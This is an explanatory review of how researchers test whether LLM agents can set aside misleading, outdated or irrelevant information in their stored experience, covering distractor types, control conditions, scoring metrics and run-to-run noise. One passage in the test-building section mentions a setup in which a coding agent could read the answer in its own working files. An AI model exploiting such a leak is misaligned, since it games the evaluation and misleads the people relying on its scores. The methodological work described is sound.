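# Testing Whether LLM Agents Can Ignore Misleading Information When Reasoning from Experience

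## Agents, past experience and the kinds of information that mislead them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop. It reads an observation, writes an action or a tool call, reads the result, and continues until the task ends. The task may be repairing a program, handling a customer's order or finding a mug in a simulated bedroom. Developers often give agents a record of earlier runs, and some of that record may be irrelevant, out of date or wrong. Researchers plant such material to test whether an agent can set it aside, or at least give it no more weight than it deserves.

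Apart from what training left in its parameters, a model can use only what is in its context, the text it has before it when it produces its next output. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write the choice of an action as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

At step t, the model, with parameters θ, assigns a probability to each possible action given its instructions I, the current observation o, and whatever memory m the system has retrieved for that step. The formula does not mark the memory as less trustworthy than the observation. The model receives both as text and has to infer from the wording which to rely on.

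The context usually also contains the model's own reasoning. The household agent in *RoMeRL* (2026), a paper on agent memory, must answer every turn with a "Thought" followed by an "Action". Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer or action is called a chain of thought. An agent's chain of thought normally stays in the context, so the model reads a mistaken thought from step five when it reaches step six.

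### How an agent learns while its parameters stay fixed

An LLM keeps nothing from one run to the next. Retraining it is expensive, and outside users of a commercial model often cannot access its parameters. So developers store text outside the model and put some of it back into the context later. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of this stored experience. Raw experience is the trajectory of one past run, which consists of its observations, actions and outcome. Condensed experience, or a lesson, is a short rule or summary that a model distils from past runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that fails three times, works out that it keeps forgetting about empty input lists, and stores a rule to check for them.

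*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes a complete example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent is in a bedroom with two desks, and its task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. After searching the drawers, it finds a mug and a desk lamp on desk 1 and takes the mug. It then writes that it needs to find a lamp, although one is right in front of it, and goes to desk 2, which has no lamp. There it writes that it has found one and tries twice to use it, but nothing happens and the run ends in failure.

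A model then reads the failed run and writes a reflection, which the system stores. The reflection contains a diagnosis (the agent should have looked for the lamp first and the mug second) and a fact (the lamp is on desk 1). On the second attempt, with this reflection in its context, the agent goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

The agent seems to have failed the first time because it tried to use a lamp at a desk that had none. Shinn and colleagues instead accept the diagnosis, which blames the agent for taking the mug before turning to the lamp, and attribute the failure to inefficient planning. But in the log of the successful run, the agent followed the same order. The lamp's location was the useful part of the lesson. The diagnosis was probably wrong but happened to do no harm, so the mistake can't be detected from the second run's success.

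That lesson applied to a second attempt at the same task, whereas *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carries lessons over to new tasks. Its agent first practises on a set of training tasks. A model then compares failed runs with successful ones, looks for patterns across the successes, and keeps a list of general rules, which it can add to, rewrite, upvote or downvote. Each new rule starts with a count of two and is deleted if the count reaches zero. One surviving rule for ALFWorld is that a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet or drawer. In a new kitchen, where the task was to cool a pan and put it on a countertop, an agent without lessons searched countertops, cabinets and drawers and failed. The agent with lessons started with the stove burners and found the pan on the second one.

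For each new household task, this agent's context contains general instructions, the full list of rules, a limit of 20 steps, the two most similar successful runs and finally the description of the room. With GPT-3.5 choosing the actions, stored experience raised the share of completed tasks from 40% to 59%. Designs of this type are still in use, although GPT-3.5 is long out of date. For example, the agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps a rolling store of at most three reflections, a limit taken from *Reflexion*.

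### What can be wrong with the record

A distractor is information that someone adds to a task and that does not help to solve it. Misleading information goes further, since it favours a wrong answer or action if the agent takes it at face value. Suppose the agent faces the lamp task again, this time with a larger and messier store of notes. It might find:

- Something irrelevant: drawer 6 holds a keychain. This is true and has no bearing on the task.
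- Something similar but beside the point: a stored run in which the agent washed a mug and put it on a desk. A search for similar tasks may well return it, but its steps lead to a sink. Researchers call a distractor a hard negative if they wrote it to resemble the information the task needs.
- Something false: the lamp is on desk 2. The agent's own thoughts in the first run already contain this error.
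- Something outdated: the lamp is on desk 1, in a note that predates someone moving it to a shelf.
- Something true but outside its scope: the mug is on desk 1. That holds in the *Reflexion* bedroom. Zhao, Huang and colleagues print a run of the same task in a room with an identical list of furniture, and there the agent finds the mug on shelf 2.
- A product of chance: the agent once opened drawer 3 first, happened to find a mug there, and stored the advice to start with drawer 3.

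The keychain should be the easiest of these to ignore, since some evidence suggests that distractors are harder to resist when they resemble the task. *No More, No Less* (2026) tests command-line agents with distractors that vary in how closely they fit the task. The model MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors with no task-specific content, 68% of those that matched only the surrounding workspace, and 50% of those aimed at the task itself. In an office setting, the hard case might be a customer order that carries the same kind of warning flag as the suspicious one but turns out to be harmless. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) includes this kind of distractor.

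Luo and colleagues point out that outdated notes often fail without any visible sign, because a note about where a lamp is matches a task about the lamp just as well after someone moves the lamp. Older information can also interfere with newer information when both are in the context. Psychologists call this proactive interference, and *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that language models' retrieval accuracy falls towards zero as the interference builds up.

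False lessons can be common enough to cancel the benefit of storing lessons. On HotpotQA, where an agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, the full *ExpeL* system scored 39%. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues added the agent's reflections on its failures to the material a model used to write rules for the agent, the score dropped to 29%, against 28% for an agent with no stored experience. They suspect that some reflections contained invented claims, though they did not isolate that cause. Shinn and colleagues found a similar problem on 50 hard programming problems, where an agent that reflected on its code without running any tests solved 52%, while the plain model solved 60%. Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its program was already correct, and it kept making harmful edits.

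Lessons that are sound elsewhere mislead agents when they rely on them instead of checking the current situation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In some, the agent relied on the page layout it had come to expect and did not inspect the live page. In others, it concluded that an item "should" exist and did not check, or it drifted towards a goal that the lesson implied but the user had not asked for.

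### Noticing, weighing and acting

To cope with misleading information in its past experience, an agent has to notice that the information is unreliable, give it the right weight in its reasoning, and then act accordingly. An agent can have some of these abilities and lack others, but a single success rate does not measure them separately.

In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), several agents hold private reports about a patient or a disaster area, and one report conflicts with the others. One prompt asks a model to identify the agent with the misleading information. A separate prompt asks for an updated account of the situation, based on all the reports and an initial description that may also be unreliable. A model could identify the bad source correctly and still copy its error into the account.

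Agents also don't always act on their stored lessons or stated intentions. In many of the failures in *No More, No Less*, the agent finishes the main task but also carries out the distractor, so a check of the main task alone would pass it. In the bedroom example, the agent wrote a plan to find the lamp before the mug but picked up the mug first, though this was harmless there.

Weighing is the least obvious of the three, because the advice to "ignore it" is right only for some of the items in the list. The keychain is irrelevant in a strict sense: its presence in drawer 6 is equally likely wherever the lamp is, so reading about it should leave the agent's estimate of the lamp's location exactly where it was. A doubtful report is different. Say the lamp is either on desk 1 or on shelf 3, and the agent's initial estimate is one chance in four for the desk. A note places the lamp on desk 1,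 and notes from this source are right seven times in ten, whichever place is the true one. The odds on the desk then go from 1:3 to

$$(1 \times 7) : (3 \times 3) = 7 : 9$$

or about 44%. Throwing the note away would leave the estimate at 25%, and believing it outright would push it to 100%. Both are mistakes. A source that is right only half the time would deserve no weight here, and one that is right three times in ten would be evidence for the shelf.

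Even at 44%, though, the shelf remains the better place to look first, as it was before the note turned up. An agent that weighed the note correctly would therefore make the same first move as one that ignored it, and a test that records only actions could not distinguish them. An agent loses little by following up a doubtful note about a desk, since looking there takes one step out of twenty, but a doubtful note in favour of deleting a file calls for more care.

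A prompt's wording can lead an agent to trust a lesson too much. *ExpeL* offers rules "as references" in its prompt for household tasks. Its prompt for a fact-checking task, which uses rules adapted from HotpotQA, makes it "MANDATORY for you to follow these insights as CLOSELY as possible", so an agent that set aside a bad rule would be disobeying its instructions.

### From the flanker task to language models

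Psychologists studied this problem in people long before language models existed. In 1974 Barbara and Charles Eriksen showed people a small group of letters for one second and asked them to press a lever one way if the target letter was H or K, and the other way if it was S or C. The target always appeared just above a fixation cross, so nobody had to search for it. People were told to ignore the irrelevant letters on either side, called flankers, but they still responded more slowly when the flankers called for the opposite response (an S among Hs) than when they called for the same one (a K among Hs). The Eriksens concluded that people cannot help processing letters that close to the target, and have to hold back their response until they have identified the letter in the target position.

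Researchers have since turned the flanker task into text for language models. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), models were almost perfect on strings whose letters all called for the same response, but got only about 40–60% right when the flankers called for the other response. The flanker results in *CogBattery* (2026) were more mixed. Interference reliably exceeded the human level only among the 18 models that could handle the matching strings. The same study found a much clearer effect in the Stroop task, where the right answer is the colour of a word that may name a different colour. When word and colour conflicted, accuracy fell from 93% to 56% in models and from 98% to 93% in people. Models with at least 27 billion parameters were much less prone to answer with the word itself. These tests are only loosely analogous to the human experiments, since a model reading text is under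 no time pressure and does not press a lever.

Work on this question extended to reasoning tasks in 2023, when Shi, Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. One problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and asks how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares the ages of Claire's father and Jessica twenty years ago. The answer is 24 with or without it, but such sentences sharply lowered the accuracy of Codex and GPT-3.5, OpenAI models of the time. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that no added sentence changed the answer to its problem, so ignoring the addition was always right in their dataset, but an agent reading its own old notes cannot assume that ignoring any part of them is right.

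## How a test is built and scored

Shi and colleagues could check their added sentences by hand because a school arithmetic problem has one answer that a person can work out in a minute. Agent tasks take more care, since the tester needs a task whose outcome a program or a judge can check, misleading information to add, evidence that an agent can still finish the task, and a clean condition, which is the same task without the addition.

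### Changing the note or changing the world

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, a method for turning existing agent tests into tests of bad advice, treat a task as an instruction t, an environment e and a grader o. They append a misleading suggestion x to the instruction and leave the environment and the grader alone:

$$(t,\ e,\ o) \rightarrow (t \oplus x,\ e,\ o)$$

The symbol ⊕ means that the second text follows the first. In the lamp task, e is the bedroom, o checks that the agent has examined the mug under the lit lamp, and x could be "I think the lamp is on desk 2". The "I think" matters because an order to use the lamp on desk 2 would give the agent two conflicting instructions, and a failure might only show that it obeyed the wrong one. For one set of programming tasks that already contain a user's guess about the cause of a bug, Wu and colleagues replaced that guess with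 the misleading suggestion.

Extra text rarely makes a task impossible, but the task may already have been broken. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that experts had already reviewed several times. They found 12 defects, all of which the benchmark's creators confirmed. One task's instructions named a different data file from the one used in the reference solution. Another task asked for molecules in a standard chemical notation, but the grader checked for drug names. An agent that follows such instructions can fail with or without a planted note, which hides any effect of the note. The wrong file name is also misleading information, and it appears even in the condition that is supposed to have none.

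An agent with access to a leaked answer would seem to resist any false note, because it would not need to rely on notes. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) warns of a setup in which a coding agent could read the answer in its own working files.

The tester can also leave the note unchanged and move the lamp. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods. It either corrupts a guide or changes the environment so that a correct guide no longer applies, for instance by closing a road. When only the guide is changed, the text is the only planned difference between the two conditions. Changing the environment is closer to how real notes go out of date.

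Changing the world may make the task harder. A detour takes longer even for an agent without a guide, so a fair test compares an agent that has the misleading guide with one that has an accurate guide, or none, in the same world with the closed road. The change may also make the task impossible, so Fu and colleagues run a program to check that a solution remains. They also had five people try a sample of the tasks.

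### What to compare the misleading condition with

If an agent does worse after the tester adds a false note, the cause may be the added length rather than the falsehood. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that scores can fall even when the added text is only whitespace. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) gives a reason to avoid using whitespace as a neutral control. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, a small model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with neutral text filling the context to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), and 36.0% with whitespace filling it to the same length. If a false note brought this model's score down to 50%, the note would look harmful compared with the neutral text but helpful compared with the whitespace.

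A heading that announces lessons from past runs may itself change how an agent behaves, whatever comes under it. Deleting the whole block would remove the heading, the length and the content together. Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore include a version that keeps the heading and leaves the space below it empty. In other versions, they shuffle the steps of a stored run, alter details of a lesson, replace the content with something irrelevant, or fill the space with meaningless symbols. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), which studies lessons that models write after chance outcomes, uses a true but irrelevant fact formatted like any other memory item.

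For the lamp task, where the lamp is on desk 1 and the false note puts it on desk 2, a full set of controls would look like this:

| Condition | Note in the agent's context | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | The total effect of adding the false note |
| Irrelevant item | Drawer 6 holds a keychain (same length and format) | The effect of the false content, apart from the extra text |
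| Correct item | The lamp is on desk 1 | Whether the agent uses notes when they are right |
| Clean rerun | None | How much results change by chance |

The choice of control can reverse a test's conclusion. In Fu and colleagues' navigation tasks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 85% of the time with an accurate guide, 72% with an incorrect one and 30% with none. The errors lowered the success rate, but the agent still did far better with the incorrect guide than with no guide, presumably because much of the guide was still right.

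Many tests leave out the correct item, and this favours agents that ignore everything. Suppose three agents each solve 60% of tasks when they have no notes:

| Invented agent | No notes | Misleading notes | Helpful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every note | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Follows every note | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| Checks notes before using them | 60% | 55% | 85% |

A test with only misleading notes ranks the first agent highest, with no drop in its score, although it would do equally well if it could not read the notes. When half the notes are helpful, the agent that checks them averages 70% and the other two average 60%. When nine in ten are helpful, the agent that follows every note averages 84%, two points more than the one that checks. Because a single average depends on the share of helpful notes the tester chose, it is better to publish separate scores for helpful and misleading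 notes.

### Five ways to express the damage

Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks in the clean condition. With misleading notes it solves 60, made up of 56 of the original 80 and 4 of the 20 it had failed. The relative drop is the fall in score divided by the clean score:

$$\frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{misled}}}{S_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{80 - 60}{80} = 25\%$$

Dividing by the clean score makes tests of different difficulty easier to compare, but it can exaggerate small changes. A fall from 20 solved tasks to 10 is a relative drop of 50%, while a fall from 80 to 60 is a relative drop of only 25%, even though it involves twice as many tasks.

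Some researchers calculate the drop only on tasks that the agent solved in the clean condition, because misleading information can't explain a failure that was there already. For the same agent this gives

$$\frac{80 - 56}{80} = 30\%$$

Stored experience can help as well as harm, so Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, count the two effects separately. Let B be the outcome of a task without memory and M the outcome with it, where 1 is success and 0 is failure:

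$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M = 1 \mid B = 0), \qquad \text{Regression} = \Pr(M = 0 \mid B = 1)$$

Suppose that, after receiving a set of lessons, an agent solves 12 of the 20 tasks it had failed but fails 8 of the 80 it had solved. Gain is 12/20, or 60%, and Regression is 8/80, or 10%. The number of solved tasks rises from 80 to 84, which looks like a modest improvement but hides the eight new failures.

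A difference-in-differences is useful when the misleading item arrives with an event that could affect the agent by itself. Nakayashiki's agents choose between two tools, one with a better record. They read that the better tool has just succeeded or failed, along with either a lesson written about that run or an irrelevant item. A failure might make an agent less likely to choose the better tool even without a lesson, so the calculation subtracts the failure's effect on agents who read the irrelevant item from its effect on agents who read the lesson.

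With invented numbers, suppose agents with the lesson choose the worse tool 30% of the time after a failure and 5% after a success, while agents with the irrelevant item do so 12% and 4% of the time. Then

$$(30 - 5) - (12 - 4) = 17 \text{ points}$$

Of the 25-point difference among agents with the lesson, 8 points would have appeared without it. In Nakayashiki's data the correction changed the result little. The rates were 11.6% and 0.1% with the lesson, a difference of 11.5 points, and 0.4% and 0.1% with the irrelevant item, a difference of 0.3 points. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 11.2 points.

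### Solved once, failed the next time

The drop on previously solved tasks can show a loss of ability where there is none, because the tester picked those tasks partly for the agent's luck on the first run. Suppose an agent solves each of 100 tasks with probability 0.7, so one clean run solves about 70. If the agent repeats only those 70 under the same conditions, it solves about 49, an apparent loss of 30%. If it repeats all 100, it also solves about 21 of the 30 it failed the first time, and the total is still about 70. By the same reasoning, a memory system that did nothing would score a Gain of 70% and a Regression of 30%.

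Real tasks differ in difficulty. If task i has probability p_i of success, the share of solved tasks that an unchanged agent should fail on a second run is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}$$

This is zero if the agent solves each task either every time or never. It can be well above zero even when results on most tasks are consistent. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. The 83 tasks it never solved don't make the solved group more stable, because they are never in it. The agent solved about 25 tasks in an average pass. The published run-to-run spread implies that the formula's numerator is about 6.8, so an unchanged agent would appear to lose about 27% of its solved tasks.

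Wu and colleagues attribute the whole drop on previously solved tasks to misleading hints, without comparing it with a second run without hints. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, misleading hints lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 45.5% to 41.6%, a relative drop of 8.7%. On the questions it had answered correctly without a hint, the drop was 24.9%. Those losses alone would have lowered the score to about 34%, but the model also correctly answered some questions it had missed before, equal to 7.4% of the full set. If the misleading hints made no question easier, these new successes were luck, and two runs without hints would show at least as many changes in each direction. The second of those runs would then have lost at least 7.4/45.5, or 16%, of the solved questions, which is most of the 24.9%. The 16% is a rough figure because some hints may have helped by accident.

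To correct this, testers can choose the tasks with one clean run and measure the clean score with another. Suppose misleading notes lower the chance of success in the first example from 0.7 to 0.5. The agent would then solve 35 of the 70 selected tasks, which appears to be a 50% drop compared with the original 70. But it would solve only 49 of those tasks in a fresh clean run, so the drop is actually 29%, which matches the true fall in the chance of success. Lee and colleagues include this kind of rerun and find a Regression of 9.7% with no memory added.

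Stricter selection can also help. The training system in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) retired coding tasks once the agent had solved them in all eight attempts. When samples of the retired tasks were tested again, the average score was about 0.95, so luck had played only a small part in the selection. This works only if the pool contains tasks that the agent can solve reliably. If the agent had a 0.7 chance of solving each task, luck alone would determine which tasks it solved eight times in a row, and its average score on them would fall back to about 0.7 in a retest. Strict selection also leaves mostly easy tasks, on which misleading notes may do less harm.

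### How many runs are enough

Whole-test scores vary too, though less than results on individual tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the setup. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased a sentence differently. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

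*CausalOdyssey* (2026) tested a system for diagnosing rare diseases after removing some of its parts. Those parts run after the diagnosis and cannot affect it, but this noise still changed accuracy on 624 patients by as much as 2.4 points. A tester who saw a change that large after adding a misleading note could easily mistake it for an effect of the note. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, at the typical level of noise, detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine runs of each, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

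Repeated runs do not replace a larger set of tasks, because asking thirty questions ten times still tests only thirty questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) shows that if a tester counts every repeat as an independent question, adding repeats can make a meaningless difference look arbitrarily significant. Lee and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate their margins of error, so all the runs of one task stay together.

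Some effects are large enough to detect despite all this. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), a model scored lower with a skill file after thirty rounds of revision than with the original file in all 16 full evaluations. Its average score fell from 39.9% to 26.7%.

Chance events in the environment can also affect scores. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that web pages time out or load slowly, and that some methods give an agent more chances to encounter these problems. A memory system that makes extra model calls could therefore look harmful even if all its lessons were sound.

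### Looking at the steps

A test that scores only the final outcome can rate an agent that was misled as more resistant than one that wasn't. Suppose one agent believes the false note, goes to desk 2, finds no lamp, turns back and still finishes the task. Another distrusts the note but fails because it uses up its twenty steps searching drawers. A record of the steps would show that the first agent went straight to desk 2, how many steps it wasted by doing so, and that the second agent's failure had nothing to do with the note.

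A program can easily count actions such as a visit to desk 2. Doubt and trust are harder to count, so researchers usually have another language model read the run and label them. The judge in Wu and colleagues' study marks each step where the agent disagrees with the bad advice or goes along with it, and must support each label with an exact quotation. The judge used by Lee and colleagues compares a failed run with a successful run of the same task without memory, and looks for the first turn where the failed run diverges in a way that leads to its failure. It may attribute the failure to a stored lesson only if the agent's reasoning refers to that lesson or its actions follow it. Even among 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory, the judge found no link to memory in 171, whereas scoring by outcome alone would have attributed all 355 to memory.

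These labels are weaker evidence than the controls. Two runs of the same agent usually diverge almost immediately even when their inputs are identical, so the lesson may not have taken effect at the point where they diverge. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge is limited to the agent's stated reasoning, which may differ from what caused the failure. To find the cause, a tester has to change the lesson and keep the rest of the history the same.

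### Who writes the history and the distractors

That is much easier if the tester writes the history. Nakayashiki scripted four versions of each earlier run, in which the agent picks the better or the worse tool and then succeeds or fails. Versions with the same tool choice differ only in outcome. Some agents then received the lesson from the run they had been told about, and others received the lesson from the version with the opposite outcome. The models only had to name the tool they would call first, so the main experiment could collect about 90,000 answers for $543. This control makes the test less realistic, because the agent never carries out its choice and has no chance to notice a mistake and recover. The results also do not show how often real agents face such situations.

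Lee and colleagues build memory from the agent's own runs, so the lessons contain the kinds of errors it makes in practice. But researchers can identify the wrong lessons only afterwards, from the failures. Live histories are even harder to compare when the agent keeps adding to its memory during the test, because a chance event early on can change the lessons it takes into every later task. Scripted histories are therefore better for showing that a false lesson can change a decision, and live runs are better for estimating how much harm such lessons do overall.

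The choice of who writes the distractors raises a similar problem. For the command-line tasks in Wu and colleagues' study, each Gemini model wrote the misleading suggestions for its own test, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote them for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, every model wrote its own. A model's drop then depends on both how easily it is misled and how persuasive the distractors are. A capable model may write itself a harder test, and a model may find its own phrasing and ideas especially plausible. Nakayashiki's models also read lessons they had written themselves, and Nakayashiki notes that the differences between models could come from either the writing or the reading.

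Giving every model the same suggestions removes this difference, although one writer's style may still affect some models more than others. Having each model read suggestions from every writer is more informative. Suppose model A's score drops 30 points when it reads its own suggestions, and model B's drops 10 when it reads its own. If B's score also drops 30 points with A's suggestions, and A's drops only 10 with B's, the two models are equally easy to mislead, but A's suggestions are more misleading.

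## Distracting facts inside a single reasoning problem

Testing a model on a single reasoning problem avoids many of the difficulties of testing agents, because the model only has to read a text and answer a question. A tester can add one distracting fact and check whether the answer changes. The problem about Jessica and Claire comes from GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), which Shi and colleagues made from 100 arithmetic problems. They used templates to add irrelevant sentences to each problem, producing 58,052 versions in all. The sentences varied in whether they shared the problem's topic, whether they mentioned someone connected to its characters, and whether their numbers were close in size to those in the problem.

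Codex, prompted with a worked example that showed the reasoning, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 versions with a distracting sentence added. It solved 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. It also did worse when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a character, such as a neighbour (68.3%), than when it mentioned a stranger (76.6%). The size of the numbers in the added sentence mattered less.

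Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, so some of the fall from 95% probably reflects lucky successes on the original problems. The same prompt gave about 60% accuracy on a general set of school problems. The accuracy gap between on-topic and off-topic sentences is safer evidence of distraction, since the choice of problems affects both kinds about equally.

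A distractor can cause an error even when the model doesn't use the number in it. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. When the problem included a sentence about her neighbour buying shampoo every ten months, Codex multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, without using the ten. When prompted to split the problem into smaller questions, it calculated as if Maria bought soap every ten months and answered $960.

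Codex solved every sampled version of only 6% of the original problems, but this is a strict test. The sample had about 40 versions of each problem, so even a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

Shi and colleagues raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1% by having the model write 20 solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. At least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the problems, so the distractor made the right answer less likely but rarely stopped the model from producing it. Adding "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt takes less computation and raised accuracy to 77.8%. Putting an irrelevant sentence in the worked example had a similar effect. Voting is harder for an agent, because 20 complete runs may place 20 orders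 or produce 20 sets of edited files.

### Distractors with a known place in the problem

GSM-IC adds one distracting sentence to each problem and scores only the final answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generates problems from dependency graphs so that it can vary the number of distractors and check the reasoning as well. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it. The arrows never form a loop, so a solver can work through the quantities in order. The solution path contains only the quantities needed for the answer.

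A program then adds distractor nodes off the path. A distractor may depend on quantities in the solution, but nothing in the solution depends on a distractor. Templates turn all the nodes into sentences, and the program shuffles them. The resulting dataset is called GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context). One of its problems, slightly reworded, goes like this:

- Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets.
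- Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets.
- Science Park has one more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets.
- The number of Seafood Supermarkets at Arts Campus is the sum of Science Park's Zion Markets, Arts Campus's T&T Supermarkets and Arts Campus's Meat Markets.
- Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets.

How many Meat Markets does Arts Campus have? To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic in GSM-DC is modulo 5, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 5 counts. With T for Arts Campus's T&T Supermarkets, Z for the Zion Markets and M for the Meat Markets, the solution is

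$$T = 3, \qquad Z = T + 1 = 4, \qquad M = 4 \times Z = 16 \equiv 1 \pmod 5$$

So the answer is 1. The sentences about Engineering Campus and the Seafood Supermarkets are distractors. The seafood sentence looks more useful than the campus sentence because it mentions all three quantities in the solution.

Yang and colleagues give each solution three scores, each either 0 or 1:

- Step accuracy is 1 if every equation is correct and uses only quantities that the model has already defined.
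- Path accuracy is 1 if the solution includes every necessary dependency and no unnecessary quantities, even if the arithmetic is wrong.
- Answer accuracy is 1 if the final answer is right.

Suppose a model finds the right answer but also calculates the number of Seafood Supermarkets, which is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, or 3 modulo 5. It gets credit for its answer but not for its path, and presumably not for its steps either, since Yang and colleagues describe path accuracy as the looser of the two. A harmless extra calculation can therefore count as a failure. Answer accuracy, however, can reward guessing, since a random guess among the five possible answers is right one time in five.

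Unfamiliar arithmetic can also lower the step score. In a problem about zoo animals, GPT-4o-mini picked out all the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0 instead of 4, the correct answer modulo 5, so it earned only the point for the path.

Before the test, the models saw five worked examples and a list of which quantities could depend on which. On problems with five reasoning steps, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so chance could move it by up to about ten points, but both falls are much larger than that. The low scores suggest that the models had trouble with the format and the modular arithmetic even with one distractor. Answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high.

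### More distractors and longer solutions

Yang and colleagues summarise the damage with a power law,

$$E \propto m^{\delta}$$

where E is the error rate, m is the number of distractors and δ describes how quickly errors increase. For Grok-3-Beta they report δ ≈ 0.11 at two reasoning steps and δ ≈ 0.49 at five, and conclude that distractors do more damage when a problem takes more steps.

The second exponent does not fit the accuracies they quote. Grok's error rate at five steps went from 57% with one distractor to 81% with fifteen, so the exponent between those points is

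$$\delta = \frac{\ln(81/57)}{\ln(15/1)} \approx 0.13$$

With δ = 0.49, the error rate would have grown by a factor of about 3.8, to an impossible 215%. Even if Grok had failed every problem with fifteen distractors, δ would have been only 0.21. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives about 0.10. The appendices do not explain how Yang and colleagues fitted δ.

The exponent is only slightly higher at five steps (0.13) than at two (0.11), so these figures are weak evidence that longer solutions are easier to disrupt. Yang and colleagues do report that accuracy fell more steeply in longer problems. GSM-IC results are mixed. With the standard prompt, Codex solved 73.5% of altered problems that took two steps and 70.8% of those that took more. When prompted to split problems into smaller questions, it solved 74.9% of the two-step problems and 81.5% of the longer ones.

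Large numbers of distractors can also do little harm. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on a chain of four rules of the form "if A, then B", with random labels instead of real names, mixed with up to 128 irrelevant rules. With 32 irrelevant rules, most models still had perfect or near-perfect accuracy. With 128, the lowest scores were 80%, and several models made no mistakes. One exception was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules. Each setting had only 20 problems, so one mistake changes a score by five points.

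The irrelevant rules share no labels with the chain by design, so a model could find the four rules it needed by matching labels. Many of GSM-DC's distractors, however, use quantities from the solution. That difference probably matters more than the number of distractors, though the two tests also differ in arithmetic and scoring.

### Documents, old chats and hard negatives

An agent is more likely to encounter a whole irrelevant document than one stray sentence. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, which adds longer distractors to 11 existing datasets. The datasets cover answering questions from documents, reasoning, alignment (including social bias) and customer-service tasks with tools. Each of the 2,766 problems has a clean version and three versions with distractors, one with random documents, one with random chat histories and one with a hard negative.

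The three document datasets came with their own hard negatives. For most of the rest, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote text that resembled the question but was of no use in answering it. A model then checked that the text neither changed the answer nor gave it away, and the researchers discarded 2.7% of the examples. These are the average scores of four of the seven models:

| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
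|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

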